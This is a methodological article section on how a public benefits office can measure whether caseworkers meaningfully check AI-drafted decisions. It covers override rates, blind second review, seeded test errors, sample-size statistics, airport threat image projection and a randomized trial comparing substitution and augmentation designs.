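### Why the override rate misleads

Many agencies would count overrides instead, because the software already records them. Suppose two offices each receive 600 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, and each office overrides 30.

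| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 24 of 30 (80%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Right recommendations overturned | 6 of 570 (1%) | 27 of 570 (5%) |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 12 | 54 |

The last row assumes each decision is a yes or no, so overturning a correct recommendation always produces a wrong decision. Office A's overrides cut the number of wrong decisions from 30 to 12, while Office B's raised it to 54. Office B would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Overriding 30 recommendations at random would correct 1.5 errors on average, so Office B's three corrections are little evidence of judgment.

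Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. The rate could fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent because a worker has stopped reading the recommendations, but a perfect checker's rate would fall by the same amount if the share of wrong recommendations dropped from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

In its guidance *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, recommends analysing why reviewers accept or reject outputs as well as how often. The count alone can't distinguish Office A from Office B.

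### Five measures of front-line oversight

An office needs five measures to judge its front-line oversight.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs that workers put right, divided by all wrong outputs | Blind second review and seeded errors |
| Right outputs overturned | Right outputs that workers changed, divided by all right outputs | Blind second review and correct test drafts |
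| Time per check | The typical time, and the share of checks too short for a careful reading | Software logs and observation |
| Problems reported upward | Caught errors whose cause reached someone able to fix it, divided by all caught errors | Override reasons and repair records |
| Unaided performance | Claims decided correctly without the system, divided by all claims decided that way | Old claims with established answers, and claims set aside for practice |

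An error counts as caught only if the final decision is right, since a worker can notice a mistake and correct it badly. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food-benefit checks, the combined method's performance fell more when reviewers failed to fix flagged errors than when the AI flagged fewer errors, because flagged cases were not searched further.

For a blind second review, the office draws a random sample of drafts, including ones that caseworkers approved. Someone removes the draft and the caseworker's decision from each file, because a reviewer who saw the draft first might make the same mistake as the caseworker. An experienced reviewer then decides the claim from the original records, phoning the claimant if necessary, and the office compares the answers.

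Reviewers can be wrong too, so a third person should settle disagreements. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score teaching videos and compared their scores with an AI judge's. One biology video put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 people accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI spotted the mistake.

Suppose that over four weeks the benefits office's caseworkers receive 1,440 drafts and override 72. A reviewer examines all 72 overrides and finds that 58 corrected an error. She also reviews a random 200 of the 1,368 approved drafts and finds two errors, or 1 per cent, which suggests about 14 errors among all 1,368. The caseworkers therefore caught 58 of about 72 errors, or about 81 per cent.

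However, that estimate depends on just two errors. The true error rate among the approvals could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, so the caseworkers may have caught anywhere from 54 to 97 per cent of the errors. At half an hour each, the 272 reviews would take 136 hours. Blind review is the best way to find out what kinds of error occur, but it is a slow way to measure how many rare errors workers catch.

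Testing also doesn't replace the ordinary check of each decision. In March 2026, Britain's data protection regulator published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* as draft guidance for consultation. According to *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the draft requires meaningful human involvement in every decision that an agency wants to keep outside the rules on solely automated decisions, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough.

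The other measures take less work. Software can log how long a caseworker had the draft open and whether she opened the original file, and the office can compare this with the time it budgeted for a careful check. A long time proves little, because she may have been doing something else, but a careful check can't take ten seconds. The share of problems that staff report upward can be very low, as with the nurses who raised the cause of only 7 per cent of the problems they met. To tell whether a poor score on unaided work reflects a loss of skill, the office needs a measurement from before the system arrived.

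### Planting errors without harming anyone

A seeded error is an output that the office knows is wrong and places in a worker's queue to see whether she catches it. In the benefits office, it could be a draft that counts a loan as income. The office can plant such drafts in six steps.

1. Tell the staff. Before the first test, managers explain to caseworkers and their union that some drafts will contain planted errors, roughly how many, and what will happen to the results. They don't say which drafts. The results should not affect anyone's pay or appraisal.

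2. Choose realistic errors. The office takes them from its override log, blind reviews and appeals, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. They should include wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals, and omissions as well as false statements.

3. Build invented claims. Someone copies a closed file, changes everything that could identify the claimant, and adds the faulty draft. A colleague who hasn't seen the planted error confirms that the right answer is clear and that a caseworker could reach it. The team also prepares some invented claims with correct drafts, to measure how often caseworkers overturn them.

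4. Seal off the test. The software must block payments, letters and data transfers for these claims, and the team should try to send one of each before it starts. The phone number in the file should reach a colleague who plays the claimant. No real claim should contain a planted error, because even a short delay could leave someone without money.

5. Put the claims in the queue. They arrive at random times, look like any others, and count towards the caseworker's workload.

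6. Reveal the result. As soon as the caseworker submits her decision, the software tells her that the claim was a test and shows her the fact that settled it. The office removes the claim from its statistics. If anything from a test ever reaches a real person or another agency, testing stops until the office has fixed the leak.

The result of such a test depends largely on which errors are used, so an office could raise or lower the score by making them more or less obvious. Dong and colleagues secretly changed some of the AI's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, before showing them to raters. The raters disagreed with 44 per cent of the changed scores and 10 per cent of the correct ones. They noticed 29 per cent of two-point changes and 55 per cent of four-point changes. They also noticed excessive praise more often than excessive criticism.

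Colleagues also need to check the planted errors. Dong et al. had to discard eight of the 34 AI scores they had changed, because the experts didn't clearly agree on the right answer or a rater would have needed knowledge from outside the video. The researchers told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. That may be acceptable in a short study, but an employer that did the same would probably lose its workers' trust.

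Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that no system found were all places where Litvak had deleted information. An office that lets an AI model invent its test errors, or check for them, should therefore have a person create some of the errors by deleting facts. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to everything. *To Err Is Human* (2025), another test of an AI error-checker, planted 90 mistakes and also had people verify each problem the checker flagged, which avoided that weakness.

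### How much a result from 50 errors can show

Suppose caseworkers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60 per cent. Another 50 errors of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual estimate of that uncertainty, called the standard error, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points.

A rough 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors either way, from 46 to 74 per cent. To halve that range, the office would need four times as many errors, or 200.

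Fifty errors are enough to detect a large change but not a small one. If caseworkers caught 40 of 50 last year and 30 of 50 this year, the true drop is likely between about 2 and 38 percentage points, so the decline is probably real. A drop from 40 to 35 could easily be due to chance.

The office could plant about 11 errors a week among its 360 drafts and reach 50 in five weeks. At 12 minutes each, checking them would take ten hours in total. But those 11 errors would join 18 real ones, so wrong drafts would make up about 8 per cent of the queue instead of 5. Because people find more errors when errors are more common, caseworkers would probably become more vigilant during the test. That is good for claimants, but the result may overstate how many errors caseworkers catch when no test is running.

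### What airports have learned from false bombs

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4 per cent. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag's X-ray again without the added image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

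The best evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). The study analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It also used the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the projected threats were also more likely to find the real items. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, less than their scores on projected threats would suggest. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners or years than for predicting how many real threats will get through.

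They are unreliable for judging one person on a few images. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill instead of luck. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 images per screener to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Results with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 0.8. A standard formula predicts the reliability of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r:

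new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Doubling the number of images from 100 to 200 would raise reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. In the benefits office, 50 seeded errors shared among ten caseworkers would give each only five. If the same formula applied, the reliability of each caseworker's score would be about 0.1, so ranking caseworkers by it would mostly reward luck. The office should use the combined score to judge its caseloads, software and training.

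Scores at the airport rose over the four years, until so many screeners were near the maximum that the test could hardly distinguish between them. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 per cent.

Some images also look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found a visible flaw in about one image in six, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Badly aligned threats were easier to find, but the effect was small. The researchers estimated that without them, screeners would have missed 12.8 per cent of projected threats instead of 11.7 per cent. Flaws were much rarer when the threat was inside a packed bag than among loose items in a tray. An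 office should likewise plant its errors in full, ordinary files and check for giveaways, such as a letter dated after the claim closed.

The airport's data had no usable count of false alarms, because screeners also rejected bags for harmless reasons such as too much liquid. Buser and colleagues add that a screener who learns that a suspicious item was not projected may wrongly assume the bag is safe. In the office, a caseworker who flags a real draft should get no message suggesting that the draft has passed a test.

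Covert tests can cover parts of the job that projected images can't, such as searching a bag by hand. To test whether caseworkers still ask about loans, the benefits office could have a trained person apply with an invented claim and mention a loan only if asked. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable test in the United States, where laboratories are given samples whose results they don't know. The paper proposes planting errors for human reviewers at AI companies and warns that people behave differently when they suspect a test.

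### A trial of substitution against augmentation

Seeded errors show how well an office's present design works, but not whether another design would serve the public better. Published tests of AI systems won't show that either. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, analysed 1,304 papers about tests for AI agents and found none that met all their criteria for public-sector use, such as realistic tasks and measures of cost and fairness. A large agency can run its own trial to compare designs.

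The trial should assign whole offices to each design at random. If caseworkers in the same office used different designs, they would share advice and habits, and one person's fault report would help both groups. In the substitution offices, the system would decide each claim and a caseworker would confirm the decision. In the augmentation offices, the caseworker would decide first and the system would then check the decision. Both groups should have the same AI model, similar claims and the same staff hours per claim, because otherwise any difference in results might only reflect better funding.

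The number of offices matters more than the number of claims, because claims from one office tend to have similar results. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of claims by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of claims reviewed per office and ρ measures how similar results are within an office. If ρ is 0.02, then 200 claims from each of 20 offices are worth about 800 independent claims, not 4,000. Reviewing 400 claims in each office would raise this only to about 890, while adding 20 more offices would raise it to about 1,600. An agency without that many offices could run the trial jointly with others.

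The test should mainly measure whether claimants got the right decision, how long it took, and whether anyone wrongly went without money. A design that helps workers catch more errors is no better for the public if it creates even more errors than it helps them catch. Blind reviewers can establish these outcomes for a random sample, and should compare the results for different groups of claimants. The agency would also record costs, staff turnover and the five measures of oversight.

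The trial should last about two years, so that experienced workers have time to lose skills and recruits have time to learn or fail to learn. Three months might be enough to show that substitution is faster, but not how it affects an office whose new caseworkers have never decided a claim. An independent panel should be able to stop the trial early if claimants in either group are clearly suffering.

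At least twice, each office should work without the system for a few days, with emergency payments available. The colonoscopy researchers could detect a loss of skill only because the doctors they studied still did some examinations without AI. The agency should also test a degraded system, such as one that stops reading attachments, using invented claims for safety, and measure how many days pass before somebody reports the fault.

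That delay could decide which design produces fewer wrong decisions. Suppose each office decides 360 claims a week and has one fault a year. In normal weeks, 1 per cent of decisions are wrong under substitution and 2 per cent under augmentation. During a fault, these rates rise to 10 and 3 per cent. If workers in an augmentation office report the fault after two weeks, the office sends out about 382 wrong decisions that year. A substitution office sends out 252 if it finds the fault equally quickly, but about 1,030 if the fault lasts 26 weeks. The totals are equal if the substitution office takes six weeks to find the fault.

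The agency should choose substitution if claimants, including those with unusual circumstances, do at least as well under it, if sampling or other checks find faults quickly, and if the office can cope while the system is off. It doesn't matter that workers who confirm the system's decisions catch few errors if few errors reach them and something else finds the faults. The agency should choose augmentation if it produces better decisions in normal weeks, or if its workers limit the damage from faults enough to make up for slower or slightly less accurate ordinary work. The better choice may differ between types of claim, so the agency should plan separate comparisons before it sees the results.

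An organization should decide before testing how it will respond to each result. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, describe two AI projects in a large public school system that worked technically but stalled because the institution wasn't ready for them. They suggest choosing between stopping, continuing only as a pilot and expanding. One possible failure they list is that human review becomes a formality and unusual cases never reach anyone qualified. If workers fail tests seeded with errors, the system should remain a pilot, however much time it saves.

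### Warning signs between tests

An office can't run a full test every week, but its ordinary records can show when it needs one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may not work, and real tests, which take far more resources. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which regulates the EU's own institutions, offers a checklist and says oversight should be proportionate to the risk. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist covers logs, performance indicators, appeals and analysis of the causes of failures. An office can use such a checklist to confirm that it keeps the right records, then test its workers when those records suggest a problem.

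| Warning sign | Possible harmless reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers agree with nearly every draft | The drafts are very accurate | Compare overrides with the known error rate, then plant errors |
| Checks become much shorter | Caseworkers have learned where to look | Repeat the seeded test, and reduce caseloads if they catch fewer errors |
| Many written reasons are identical | Many claims are alike | Ask caseworkers to explain a few decisions from the file |
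| Nobody reports a problem | There are no recurring faults | Find out who knew about the last fault before its repair, and why they kept quiet |
| Only appeals reveal errors | The deciding fact was not available earlier | Search for the same error among people who did not appeal |

Caseworkers' near-total agreement with the drafts is much more informative once the office knows how often the drafts are wrong. If 5 per cent are wrong and caseworkers agree with 99 per cent, they can't have caught more than a fifth of the errors, even if every override was right. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the same rate of agreement could mean they caught every error.

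Identical reasons on the form may mean that the office asks for too many, so it should ask for them only where it will read them. If nobody reports problems, it may be because earlier reports changed nothing.

Appeals may correct only a small share of wrong decisions, as they did in Michigan, so the office should search more widely when an error emerges only on appeal. For each successful appeal, it should find out whether a caseworker could have caught the error from the file or with a phone call, and look for approved claims with the same feature.

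The office should also decide, before it sees any results, how low the catch rate can be before it acts. Suppose it expects caseworkers to catch 80 per cent of seeded errors and they catch 30 of 50. Even the top of the likely range for their true catch rate, 74 per cent, is below what it expects. It should then have a second caseworker check every refusal and debt until a new test shows that the first check works again.
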